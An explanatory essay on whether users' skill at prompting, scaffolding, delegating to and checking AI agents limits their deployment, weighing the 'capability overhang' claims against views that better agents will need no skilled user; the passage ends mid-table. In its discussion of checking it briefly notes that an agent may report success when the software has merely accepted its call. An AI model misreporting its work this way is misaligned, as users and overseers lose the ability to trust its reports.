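# User skill as a limit on the deployment of AI agents, and its place in AI forecasts

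## What user skill is and when it counts as a limit

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as files, commands or a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps. When a worker asks about sales figures, a chatbot only returns text, while an agent can open the workbook, correct a formula, redraw the chart and save the result. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems, that leading agents can keep working for several days, given "suitable orchestration". Part of that orchestration falls to the user, who has to tell the agent what to do (prompting), connect it to the right files (scaffolding), decide how far it may go alone (delegation) and judge what comes back (checking). User skill means ability in these four activities.

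People get very different amounts of work out of the same agent, and lack of skill is one explanation. If it is the main one, the deployment of agents (their actual use in work) will lag behind what the models can do until users learn, and forecasts of AI's economic effects have to allow for the lag. Training users will change little if skill is only a minor factor, because slow deployment would then be due to the agents or the organisations that buy them.

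### One office task, four skills

Xu and colleagues' running example is updating a business report, along with its source workbook and slides, when new data arrive. Suppose a sales manager does this every month and now wants an agent to do it. The agent consists of a model, which interprets text and proposes the next action, and a harness, the software that supplies the model with context, runs the actions and returns the results. The two work in a loop as the agent reads the folder, finds the cells that the new data affect, recalculates, edits the charts and slides, and checks its changes. Products of this kind are on sale to office workers. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) described one, Anthropic's Cowork, in which the user gives the system access to a folder and it plans and carries out the task without step-by-step prompts.

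Prompting is writing the instructions and context that a model works from. An unskilled user types "update the report with the new numbers". Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and they point out that a vague request also transfers much of the discretion over how to do it. Here the agent has to decide whether growth means growth since last month or since the same month last year, and whether refunds count. The report will look finished whatever it decides. A skilled user names the file, the comparison, the exclusions and the readers. People also give each other vague instructions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that experienced staff often misjudge what a junior colleague knows and so ask for too little in too few words.

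Scaffolding is the software, tools, stored instructions and checks set up around a model so that it can do longer work. The vendor supplies much of it as the harness, and the user adds the rest. A manager who is weak at scaffolding pastes figures into a chat window and copies the answers back by hand. The agent has no access to the workbook behind the chart, and she has to explain everything again next month. A more skilled manager connects the agent to the folder, leaves last month's approved report there as an example to follow, and adds a small script that compares every total on the slides with the workbook. She also saves her instructions in an instruction package, which is a reusable and shareable set of instructions and tools for an agent. The products call this package a "skill", but that word is best kept for human skill. A colleague can use the package without knowing how to build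 one, so a firm may need only a few people who are good at scaffolding.

Delegation is choosing what work to hand to an agent, saying what counts as done, and deciding how far to let it run alone. Tomašev and colleagues list traits of a task that bear on the choice, and the sales report shows several of them. Recomputed totals are easy to verify, but an email to the board can't be taken back. Explaining why sales fell in the north takes context that may exist only in the manager's memory. The tone of the summary is a matter of taste, so it needs a round or two of comments. A weak user may delegate too little, handing over only the spelling or insisting on approving each cell, and save no time. Or she may delegate too much and let the agent send the report out before anyone has read it. She lacks what Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibration, a level of trust that matches the agent's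 real capability.

Checking is judging whether an agent's result is right and fit for use. An agent's slides may look tidy while one chart still plots last month's data. Xu and colleagues distinguish an action the agent has attempted, a call the software has accepted, an effect present in the file, and an effect someone has verified against the requirement. The agent may report success when the software has only accepted its call. A weak user either trusts that report or recalculates everything by hand, which takes up the hour the agent had saved. A better checker takes three or four figures that the board will act on and traces them to their source cells. A quick look is a poor safeguard because the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the failures they thought most severe as the hardest to notice.

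Chatbots demand some of this too, but a user can often fix a bad chatbot prompt by sending another message. In explaining the barriers that novices meet, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) says that users of agents must also limit the system's autonomy, inspect its progress, step in at the right moment and recover from failures. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Framework* divides user skill differently, into delegation, description (close to prompting), discernment (close to checking) and diligence, which means taking responsibility for what one does with AI. It has no separate category for scaffolding, which is an important omission for agents because a good set-up keeps working after the person who made it has left.

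### Expertise, access and willingness

Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, as distinct from knowledge of how to use AI. Crowston and Bolici make the same distinction, between domain knowledge and prompting knowledge, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*. For example, an accountant who has never used an agent knows that refunds do not belong in the total, which an enthusiast who runs six agents at once may not know.

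Skill with agents and domain knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Crowston and Bolici expect people with domain knowledge to assess an AI's output faster and more accurately, and Anthropic's *AI Fluency* glossary includes "problem awareness", a clear understanding of one's goals and of the work, under delegation. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) combines the two in an economic model that gives each user a single "readiness" to delegate, which may reflect knowledge of the task, ability to specify objectives, ability to integrate the AI's work, and time savings. That suits his purpose of working out how a company should design and price a range of AI products, but it would be a bad measure of user skill, because a lack of skill with agents and a lack of domain knowledge have different remedies. A short course can teach someone to write a brief and set up a folder, but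 accounting takes years to learn. Anyone who attributes an experienced accountant's good results to her skill with agents will expect too much from such a course.

Access is separate from skill and depends on price and permission. In October 2026, Anthropic opened its agent Claude Duet to users on two of its plans, Pro and Max, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An employer may also pay for an agent but forbid staff to connect it to customer records. Skill cannot overcome either obstacle. Researchers studying the internet drew the same distinction earlier, calling unequal access to computers and connections a first-level divide, and unequal frequency of use, purposes and skills among people who had access a second-level divide. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) applies both terms to AI.

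The second-level divide still mixes skill with other things. Van Dijk's *A Framework for Digital Divide Research* separates four kinds of access: mental (interest in the technology and freedom from anxiety about it), material, skills, and usage (having real occasions to use it). Willingness to use AI belongs with mental access. A manager may have the licence and the ability to use an agent and still prefer to write her own report, because she enjoys it or distrusts the agent. In a usage log, she looks the same as a colleague who tried and failed to get the agent working.

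She may also be right. *Position* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling a half-hour team meeting that avoids Thursdays. Explaining the request to an agent and clearing up the ambiguities can take longer than a few clicks in a calendar. A user who does such a task herself is delegating well, but measuring skill by the number of tasks delegated would make her look unskilled.

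### Complements and bottlenecks

Two terms from economics help to say what "skill limits deployment" means. A complement is something that raises the value of a technology when the two are used together. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give the general form: activities are complements if doing more of one increases the return to doing more of the other. Write f(skill, agent) for the value of the work done. Skill and agent quality are complements if

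f(high, strong) − f(low, strong) ≥ f(high, weak) − f(low, weak).

The gain from moving a user from low to high skill is at least as large with a strong agent as with a weak one. It follows that the gain from switching to a stronger agent is at least as large for a skilled user as for an unskilled one.

The inequality need not hold. A strong agent might ask about refunds unprompted and check its own charts, which would shrink the skilled user's advantage. Crowston and Bolici use "levelling effect" for cases where AI brings a novice close to an expert's performance, and "multiplier effect" for cases where AI widens the gap between them.

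A factor is a bottleneck if increasing it, with everything else fixed, would noticeably raise the amount or value of the work agents do. A skill can be a valuable complement without being a bottleneck. Email would be worthless to an office that could not read, but teaching reading would not increase email use in a modern office because the staff can already read. A scarce skill can also fail to be a bottleneck if something else limits the work. If the manager's firm requires a director to sign every report an agent prepares, and the director has time for five a week, teaching the staff to delegate more would only add to the reports waiting for a signature.

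Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes the opposite case, in which the human step slows the work. He writes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He calls such steps weak links and argues that large economic gains have to wait until automation has removed most of them. Directing an agent could be a weak link if few people can do it well and no other constraint limits deployment first.

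### An accounting identity

A simple identity keeps the possibilities in order:

value of agent work = people with access × tasks each delegates × success rate × value per success.

Liu and colleagues have published a related formula for the return on using an agent, which multiplies the gain in quality over a human baseline by the human time saved and divides by the monetary cost. They rightly subtract the time the user spends writing prompts, clarifying, refining and verifying from the time saved. But an agent that only matches the human baseline scores zero, however many hours it saves. The identity avoids this by treating a result that meets the standard as a success and counting the hours saved as part of its value.

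In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 office workers, and 400 of them have access to an agent. Each of the 400 delegates five tasks a week, and 60% of the tasks succeed. A task takes an hour by hand, and an hour is worth $60. The user spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking the result, so each success saves half an hour, worth $30.

| Change (invented figures) | People with access | Tasks per person per week | Success rate | Value per success | Weekly value |
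|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 5 | 60% | $30 | $36,000 |
| Better prompts | 400 | 5 | 66% | $30 | $39,600 |
| Quicker checking | 400 | 5 | 60% | $45 | $54,000 |
| Wider delegation | 400 | 10 | 60% | $30 | $72,000 |
| Access for everyone | 1,000 | 5 | 60% | $30 | $90,000 |

Skill can affect the number of tasks, the success rate and the value per success, while access depends on the firm. In this example, the gain from better prompts is a tenth of the gain from wider delegation, although both are gains in skill. A trial that measured only success rates would miss most of the effect of skill. The factors are also complements, because they are multiplied together and an increase in one raises the return on the others. Better prompts add $3,600 a week when 400 people have access and $9,000 when 1,000 do.

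A 10% increase in any factor raises value by 10%, so a factor's place in the formula does not by itself make it a bottleneck. But the factors differ in how much they can grow. The success rate cannot exceed 100%. If it is 60%, perfect skill could raise it by two thirds, but if a better model lifted every user to 90%, perfect skill could raise it by only a ninth. The amount of delegated work also limits the gain. Crowston and Bolici apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which implies that if a tool takes over a tenth of a job, the whole job can go at most about 11% faster. Five one-hour tasks are an eighth of a forty-hour week, so even a flawless, instant agent would speed up these workers by only about 14% until they delegated more.

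The table changes only one factor at a time, but users who double the number of tasks they delegate will probably choose harder ones. If the extra five succeed only 40% of the time, the average success rate falls to 50% and the weekly value is $60,000 instead of $72,000. The most productive users may therefore have an unimpressive success rate. The table also leaves out the time lost to failures. If each failed attempt wastes half an hour of the user's time, the starting value drops from $36,000 to $12,000, and better prompts raise it to $19,200, a gain of 60% where the table shows 10%. A small improvement in skill can thus matter a good deal when failures waste a lot of time, and hardly at all when the user can spot a failure at once and move on.

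To use the identity with real numbers instead of invented ones, a forecaster has to find out how large an effect skill now has on each of the three factors it can change, setting aside domain expertise, access and willingness. The forecaster also has to find out how long that effect will last, since better agents may even out the differences between users or multiply them. Both answers are needed to work out how much delay, if any, to add for users who have yet to learn.

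## The view that users hold back what agents can already do

The delay to allow for would be longest if agents can already do far more than people ask of them. OpenAI argued in January 2026 that they can, and called the shortfall a capability overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines this overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which OpenAI published three days later, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users are using them. The difference matters because OpenAI can measure use in its logs, which don't record value.

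### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens used by ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay $20 a month for the same reasoning models and tools. Reasoning tokens are the small pieces of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber, not counting their use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Across more than 70 countries, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many as those in the lagging ones.

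The comparison's main strength is that it covers people who pay for the same plan, so price and permission can't easily explain the sevenfold gap. OpenAI also found that many paying users had never tried the more powerful tools. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model.

But the sevenfold figure compares users with one another, and OpenAI concedes that it does not measure how far any of them fall short of what the model can do. Token counts also don't measure value. A worthless logic puzzle may take thousands of reasoning tokens, far more than a two-line correction to a contract that prevents a lawsuit. A muddled request can set off more reasoning than a clear one, and even a skilled user will have a low count if her job poses few hard questions. In terms of the identity above, token counts roughly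 indicate how much work people delegate, but give hardly any idea of how often it succeeds or what a success is worth.

OpenAI claimed more than its data showed. *AI for self empowerment* concludes that power users "can produce more economically valuable work", and Fortune (2026) quoted the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying they use seven times "the amount of intelligence". The German technology site heise online objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that OpenAI was treating heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity, and that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. OpenAI does have some evidence for the link from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*,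 workers who saved more than ten hours a week used eight times as much AI as those who saved none. But people whose work suits AI would both use it more and save more time, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

The country figures are even weaker evidence. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, and Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, infers that income alone does not explain the gap. But according to OpenAI's methodology note, twenty dollars is a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people there who pay it are probably unusually keen users. The report also lists internet connections, language coverage and the mix of industries as possible causes.

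### Delegation as management

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has a better account of how skill would turn into value. He holds the view in a strong form. The latest models can "reliably do weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed", wrote Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*. His explanation of what guiding them involves is in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in his newsletter. He argues there that directing an agent is a form of management, and that whether to delegate depends on three quantities: the time T that the user would need to do the task herself, the probability p that the agent's result is good enough, and the time c that she spends requesting, waiting for and evaluating it. Written as an inequality, delegating saves time on average if

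p × T > c.

Suppose the user tries the agent once and does the task herself if it fails. She always spends c, and with probability 1 − p she also spends T, so her average is c + (1 − p)T. This is less than T exactly when pT is greater than c. If she instead keeps asking until the result is good, she needs 1/p attempts on average and spends c/p, which leads to the same condition. The second calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. This favors the agent, because an agent that failed for lack of a fact will probably fail again without it.

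Mollick's first example is a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check. Delegating it is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than half the time, or more than two thirds of the time if the request also takes ten minutes to write. A ten-hour task is worth delegating if the agent has more than a 30% chance of success, even if instructing and checking take three hours.

Mollick then uses figures from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI and human work on professional tasks. Human experts took an average of seven hours to do a task, and checking the work took an hour. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, tied with or beat the humans 72% of the time. The average saving is therefore 72% of seven hours, or 5.04 hours, minus the time spent writing the prompt and checking the result. Mollick puts the saving at three hours, which implies that prompting and checking take about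 two hours, one for each.

Skill can raise p and lower c. In an invented example with the same seven-hour task, a user who writes a poor brief succeeds half the time and spends three hours instructing the agent and checking its work, so she saves half an hour on average. A colleague who succeeds 85% of the time and spends an hour and a half saves almost four and a half hours, about nine times as much, although the colleague's success rate is less than double. The time saved by a higher success rate also grows with the length of the task. An increase of ten percentage points saves an average of 0.7 hours on a seven-hour task and four hours on a forty-hour one. So if agents take on longer work and the difference in success rates persists, skill will matter more.

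The inequality assumes that the user can tell a good result from a bad one. If she can't, she will accept some failures and face the consequences later.

Mollick says a good brief should contain much the same information a manager would give a new member of staff: the purpose of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, what counts as finished, which outputs are due along the way and at the end, and what to check before reporting back. Many professions already have documents for this, such as software developers' product requirements, film directors' shot lists and the US Marines' five-paragraph order. Mollick reports that all of these work well as prompts.

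His evidence is a four-day class in which he asked students, mostly executives taking an MBA alongside their jobs, to create a start-up. Few had ever written code. With coding agents and chatbots, most built a prototype with a working core feature, and he estimates that they got about ten times as far as students used to in a semester. He credits their experience of scoping problems and recognising bad work. He may be right, but he had no comparison group of inexperienced students with the same tools, and his students also knew their own fields, which might account for much of the result. A reader of One Useful Thing, an engineer with twenty years in infrastructure, replied that he catches an agent's errors in seconds in his own specialty but takes far longer to evaluate marketing copy. Another reader thought the advice was already out of date, because an agent can interview the user, write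 the brief itself and do the first review.

### Whether early users keep their lead

Holders of this view also expect the gap to grow. If people become skilled with agents by using them, and skilled people use them more, then the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing", as Anthropic (2026) writes in a report on how people learn to use its model Claude. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, told Axios that users can develop these skills (*Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, 2026). Claude's longer-standing users do succeed somewhat more often, though they may have been more capable to begin with. Osborne applies the argument to countries and warns that those left behind may find the gap "difficult to reverse".

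OpenAI's business customers seem to fit the pattern. In OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, firms at the 95th percentile generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many a year earlier. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which compares the top tenth of firms with the middle tenth, the ratio rose from 2.6 in January 2026 to 8.3 in June.

Neither increase shows that skill is compounding. For the newer figure, OpenAI ranks the firms again every month, so the leaders in June may not be the firms that led in January. Agents also generate far more text per task than chatbots do, and by June Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens in the comparison. A firm that moved its staff from chat to agents would rise sharply on this measure even if they had learned nothing. OpenAI says that leading firms need more than access, and its *From assistance to execution*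 (2026) lists shared workflows, data infrastructure and governance as well as employee learning.

Between Anthropic's two latest reports, usage became more evenly spread across American states but less evenly spread across countries. The ten heaviest-using states' share of American per-person usage fell from 40% to 38%, while the top 20 countries' share of the world total rose from 45% to 48%.

Mollick's class also poses a problem for the compounding argument. If experienced managers can learn to direct agents in four days, a firm that starts a year late has not lost much. An early lead keeps growing only if practice keeps improving people's skills for a long time, those skills stay useful when the next model arrives, and they are hard to copy. But a latecomer can often borrow a colleague's instruction package.

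### A gap in skill or a product people don't need

The technology analyst Benedict Evans draws the opposite conclusion from low use. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argues that talk of a capability gap seems to be "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that people want enough to keep using. He points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only 5% pay. Someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week may not find a use for a better model either. A blank screen may give her no idea what to ask, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what she needs.

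Evans's figures cover all ChatGPT users, including people who only ask for recipes, so they are weak evidence about office workers with agents. But OpenAI's sevenfold gap also comes from ChatGPT, so his objection to that figure is a good one.

The best reply is that demand appeared once the product changed. *Enterprise signals* reports that after February 2026 the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal work. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, which may have been tiny. Still, such growth would be unlikely if office workers had no use for the product.

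This reply concedes part of Evans's argument, and some holders of the view concede more. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, plans to close the gap by building better products, as she outlines in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. In *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, Mollick (2026) calls a chatbot "a bad way to get real work done" and traces much of the overhang to the ways people interact with AI. If they are right, the overhang exists, but a better interface could shrink it without training users. Evans mentions that Anthropic's Cowork asked its users to install Git, a programmer's tool for tracking versions of files. An accountant who gave up at that point lacked a skill that was needed only because of how Anthropic had built the product.

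To answer Evans, OpenAI would have to teach light users with ordinary office jobs, without changing the product, and find that they delegate more useful work and still do so months later. Evans would have to show that such users return to their old habits after training, or that a redesigned product raises use among untrained people.

### How much plain prompting already gives

Thane Ruthenis, who does mathematical and conceptual research, accepts that AI is useful but doubts that elaborate techniques add much. He estimates that a user gets 80% of the value available from today's models with a standard chatbot and a decent coding agent, "both prompted the obvious way". Getting the remaining 20% requires teams of agents, optimised prompts, home-made memory systems and custom software, and he thinks most people would spend more time on these than they saved.

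If he is right, perfect skill would multiply a plain user's gains by only 1.25. Others suggest far larger gains. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he could be "10X more powerful" if he put the available tools together properly, and that failing to do so felt like a "skill issue" (quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*). Mollick (2026) reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* that executives have described teams of two or three people who became ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, though he adds that their companies struggle to make use of it. The models also improved during that year, so the gains can't all be due to skill.

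None of these numbers is a measurement. Ruthenis bases his on his own trials and acknowledges that he may lack the skill. His work may also include little that agents can automate, while a company with a lot of repetitive paperwork has more. One programmer replied that his coding agent became much better once he let it run code interactively and wrote documentation for it, which is fairly modest scaffolding.

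Another reply is that learning to use agents well saves time later. One heavy user recommends spending about ten hours a week on it, even if that takes more time than it saves for now, partly because agents slow people down at first. An agent that works for anywhere from one to ten minutes at a time breaks the user's concentration, and she has to learn to run several tasks at once or keep small jobs ready for the gaps. Whether the learning is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes and how much it saves. Suppose plain use saves someone eight hours a week and perfect use would save ten. A single ten-hour course that closed the whole gap would make up for the time it took in five weeks. Ten hours of tinkering every week would gain her at most two hours, a net loss of eight, until better models increased the time that skill could save.

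Ruthenis's estimate is compatible with a large overhang. It applies to people who already have a good agent and give it their work, which many workers don't yet do. They lack the basic skill of handing an agent a suitable task, which is easy to teach. To show that advanced skill is also a bottleneck, Karpathy's side would need to compare similar people doing the same work with a plain set-up and with an elaborate one. The elaborate one would have to do better by much more than a quarter, after subtracting the hours spent learning and building it. For Ruthenis's estimate to hold, the plain set-up would have to deliver about four fifths of the gain, in ordinary office jobs as well as in research like his own.

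## The view that weak agents are the problem and better ones will need no skilled user

Office workers may ask so little of their agents simply because the agents can't yet do most of the work. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes roughly this position in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models lack. He was writing about firms and didn't discuss user skill, but if the agents are the problem, a skilled user can't get much more out of them than anyone else.

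Other people accept that user skill matters today but predict that better agents will soon do the user's part themselves. This view and the view that weak agents are the problem both imply that a firm should not spend much on training its staff, so they are easy to confuse. But they differ on whether skill matters today, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Patel's hiring comparison

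Patel notes that firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. He imagines an AI as capable as a human employee. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Once the firm had vetted one copy, it could start as many more as it liked without risking another bad hire. Such an AI would be easier to take on than a person, so firms would adopt it quickly and spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Firms aren't doing this, so Patel concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable as the people firms employ.

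The conclusion follows, but it is only that firms can't yet buy a replacement for an employee, which few people dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that firms' own procedures also slow things down, yet he agreed that human-level AI had not arrived. An agent that can do a third of a job can't replace an employee, but it could still save a lot of time if somebody had the skill to pick out that third, brief the agent and check the result. The hiring comparison has no bearing on how much a skilled user could gain this way.

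A reader of Dwarkesh Podcast raised a related objection, writing that Patel would be arguing that today's models were useless for coding if nobody had built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model can do far more programming through Claude Code than through a chat window. The example is a good reason not to infer from low use that a model is weak, but it gives less support to the idea that user skill is the limit, because Anthropic's engineers built the tool and programmers only had to install it.

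Patel's own experience is better evidence for his view. He told Amodei that he had spent years trying to build AI tools for his podcast, and that he still hires people for tasks that involve only text. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help it improve as he would an employee. Patel is a keen, practised user, and he still can't get the work done. But choosing clips depends heavily on taste, much more than producing a monthly sales report does.

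Some of the comparison's premises are also doubtful. Reading every file in minutes helps only if the files contain what the worker needs. Patel himself describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and a new assistant learns from a few corrections which dots are macrophages. Patel sees this as the ability that models lack. A skilled user can make up for part of it by writing the corrections down, so the disagreement with Mollick depends on how much of a job can be written down.

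Vetting an agent on one task may not show how well it will do the next, either. Another reader, replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that a model's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next and are hard to anticipate. A firm that has watched an agent handle fifty invoices correctly therefore has less reason to trust it with the fifty-first than it would a clerk with the same record.

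### Do new employees need a skilled manager too?

Patel compares an agent with an employee, but employees need managers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compared the idea that using AI takes no skill to saying "there's no learning curve to being a manager".

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, measured how far skill at managing people overlaps with skill at managing AI agents. They had 249 people lead teams of three through puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each team member held some clues that the others lacked, and the leader had to draw them out and decide on an answer. Each leader led six human teams and six teams of AI agents. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.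 Leaders' scores with people and with agents had a correlation of 0.81 after correction for measurement error. Good leaders asked more questions in both settings, but they didn't write more words.

This supports Patel's view in one way. Firms hire people even though people do much better under a good manager, so the need for a good manager can't by itself stop firms from using agents. Many firms already employ managers whose skill should carry over to agents. However, a firm needs only one manager for several employees, whereas if everyone has an agent, even junior clerks have to manage, and there may not be enough people with the skill.

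The result casts some doubt on the prediction that better agents will need no skilled user, because human employees can already learn on the job and their results still depend on who leads them. The puzzles probably exaggerate this dependence, since the rules made the leader responsible for collecting the clues, whereas a competent new employee would ask her colleagues herself.

### The argument from revenue

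Patel also argues from AI companies' revenue, which he puts four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. The gap was enormous in 2025, but nearer three orders of magnitude. Four orders of magnitude below $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone took in $9 billion to $10 billion that year, by Amodei's account.

Revenue is also a poor measure of work done. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, and competition pushes prices towards costs. If an agent did $100 of work for $1 of computing, and its maker charged only that $1, the maker's revenue would be a hundredth of the work's value.

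Revenue has grown very fast since then. When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* put the company's growth rate at 1,400%. Patel would expect sales to rise quickly as models improve, but they would also rise quickly if users were learning what to do with the models or if firms were finishing their security reviews. The growth therefore doesn't favour his explanation over the others.

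### The drop-in worker of 2024

The best-known argument that the need for skill will pass is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. He thought much of the model's ability was going to waste because of handicaps that developers could remove fairly easily, and he called removing them "unhobbling".

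He expected three steps to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. A firm could give it a large project and expect the finished work weeks later. First, a model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) could absorb a company's documents and conversations, as a new employee does in the first month. Second, training it to plan and to correct its own errors would let it work on a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. Third, it would learn to use a computer as people do, including email, shared documents and video calls.

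Aschenbrenner argued that weaker models take "tons of schlep", or tedious effort, to integrate into a firm's work, while a drop-in worker would take very little. Firms might therefore still be integrating the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would then jump. If so, someone who spent a year mastering a weak agent's quirks might have done better to wait.

Part of this has happened. Agents arrived roughly on his schedule, and the leading ones can work for days if somebody sets them up well. Amodei recalled in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he still named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment.

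Learning a job the way a new employee does has proved harder. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though a year earlier he thought even human-level AI was a decade or two away. He still maintains that the models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Nor have agents replaced the staff at companies that use them most. In *Transcript*, a member of the media company Every says agents are about as common as people in its internal chat, yet there seems to be more human work than ever. Its staff has grown from four to about 30 since the days of GPT-3. A successful young company might have hired even faster without agents, but the people Every hires are evidently doing something the agents can't.

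### How an agent could do the user's part

If the sales manager from the earlier example types only "update the report with the new numbers", a better agent could make up for her poor brief by asking whether refunds count.

The evidence for this mechanism is strong. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 software projects on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of the projects when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. A client who supplies complete requirements therefore gets 12.5 times as many working projects as one who doesn't if the agent can't ask questions, but only about 1.5 times as many if it can.

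Real clients are less helpful than simulated ones. Li and colleagues' client was a model that knew all the requirements, and another model reviewed its replies before the agent saw them. A real client such as the sales manager may never have thought about refunds. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that the questions users can answer tend to concern behaviour they can observe, and that questions about a program's internal state are best avoided. Li and colleagues also told their agents to ask questions. Models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for picking out the questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. A vendor could build such a method into the harness without the manager needing to know about it.

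An agent could also find much of the answer without asking her, by opening last month's report and seeing that it leaves out refunds. Amodei told Patel that a future system might learn to edit his podcast by watching earlier episodes, reading viewers' comments on them, going through the history of past edits, and questioning Patel and his staff. Patel suggested that coding agents can manage without learning on the job because a company's code already records so much of what they need, which may be true of few other jobs. Amodei answered that an agent learns from reading the code what might take a new engineer six months to learn.

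An agent with memory would save the manager from explaining the refunds again next month. One reader, replying to Patel's essay, suggests that an agent could learn a job by keeping notes in files. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* (2026), the head of AI at the investment firm Arca describes agents that the firm already has, with persistent memory and workflows that last for days. But Arca runs them on a custom harness, so a few people there still needed considerable skill at scaffolding, even if their colleagues did not. Notes also don't change the underlying model. Jack Clark's newsletter quotes a statement from Noeri, a start-up trying to build models that go on learning: "Most AI today is trained once and then frozen".

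Choosing tools and effort is probably the easiest part of the user's job to automate. Some of OpenAI's business users had never tried a reasoning model, but they wouldn't need to choose one if the product automatically reasoned longer when necessary. Agents can also take over some scaffolding. In 2024 Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software issues, and 14% to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. Anyone can use a product with this kind of scaffolding built in, including the many users who couldn't have built it themselves.

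An agent can also write the prompts for other agents. Noeri reports that a small model directing a team of models and tools can outperform the leading models at a fraction of the cost. The manager would then write one brief instead of five. But if the lead agent misunderstood that brief, all five agents would work from the same mistake.

Checking will probably be the last of the four skills to become unnecessary. An agent can recalculate its totals and look at its slides, but if the totals rest on a wrong assumption that refunds count, they will pass its own check. Li and colleagues' agents could test their software before submitting it, but the best model, GPT-6 Astra, still failed 33 of the 100 projects. Even after the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the agents got it wrong in 3% to 6% of cases.

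People may even need to do more checking as agents improve. Clark's *Import AI 447* (2026) summarises an economics paper which concludes that if machines do most tasks, control over the economy will depend on people's capacity to monitor and verify them. Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026) gives the small example of a feature that once took engineers three weeks and may now take three hours, which moves the bottleneck to testing whether the feature was a good idea.

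### What each claim predicts

The two claims, and the rival view that early users' lead will grow, imply different outcomes when a better model arrives. The table gives invented figures for the hours each user saves per week.

| Claim | Unskilled user, weak agent | Skilled user, weak agent | Unskilled user, strong agent | Skilled user, strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are too weak | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
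| Skill is a temporary need | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
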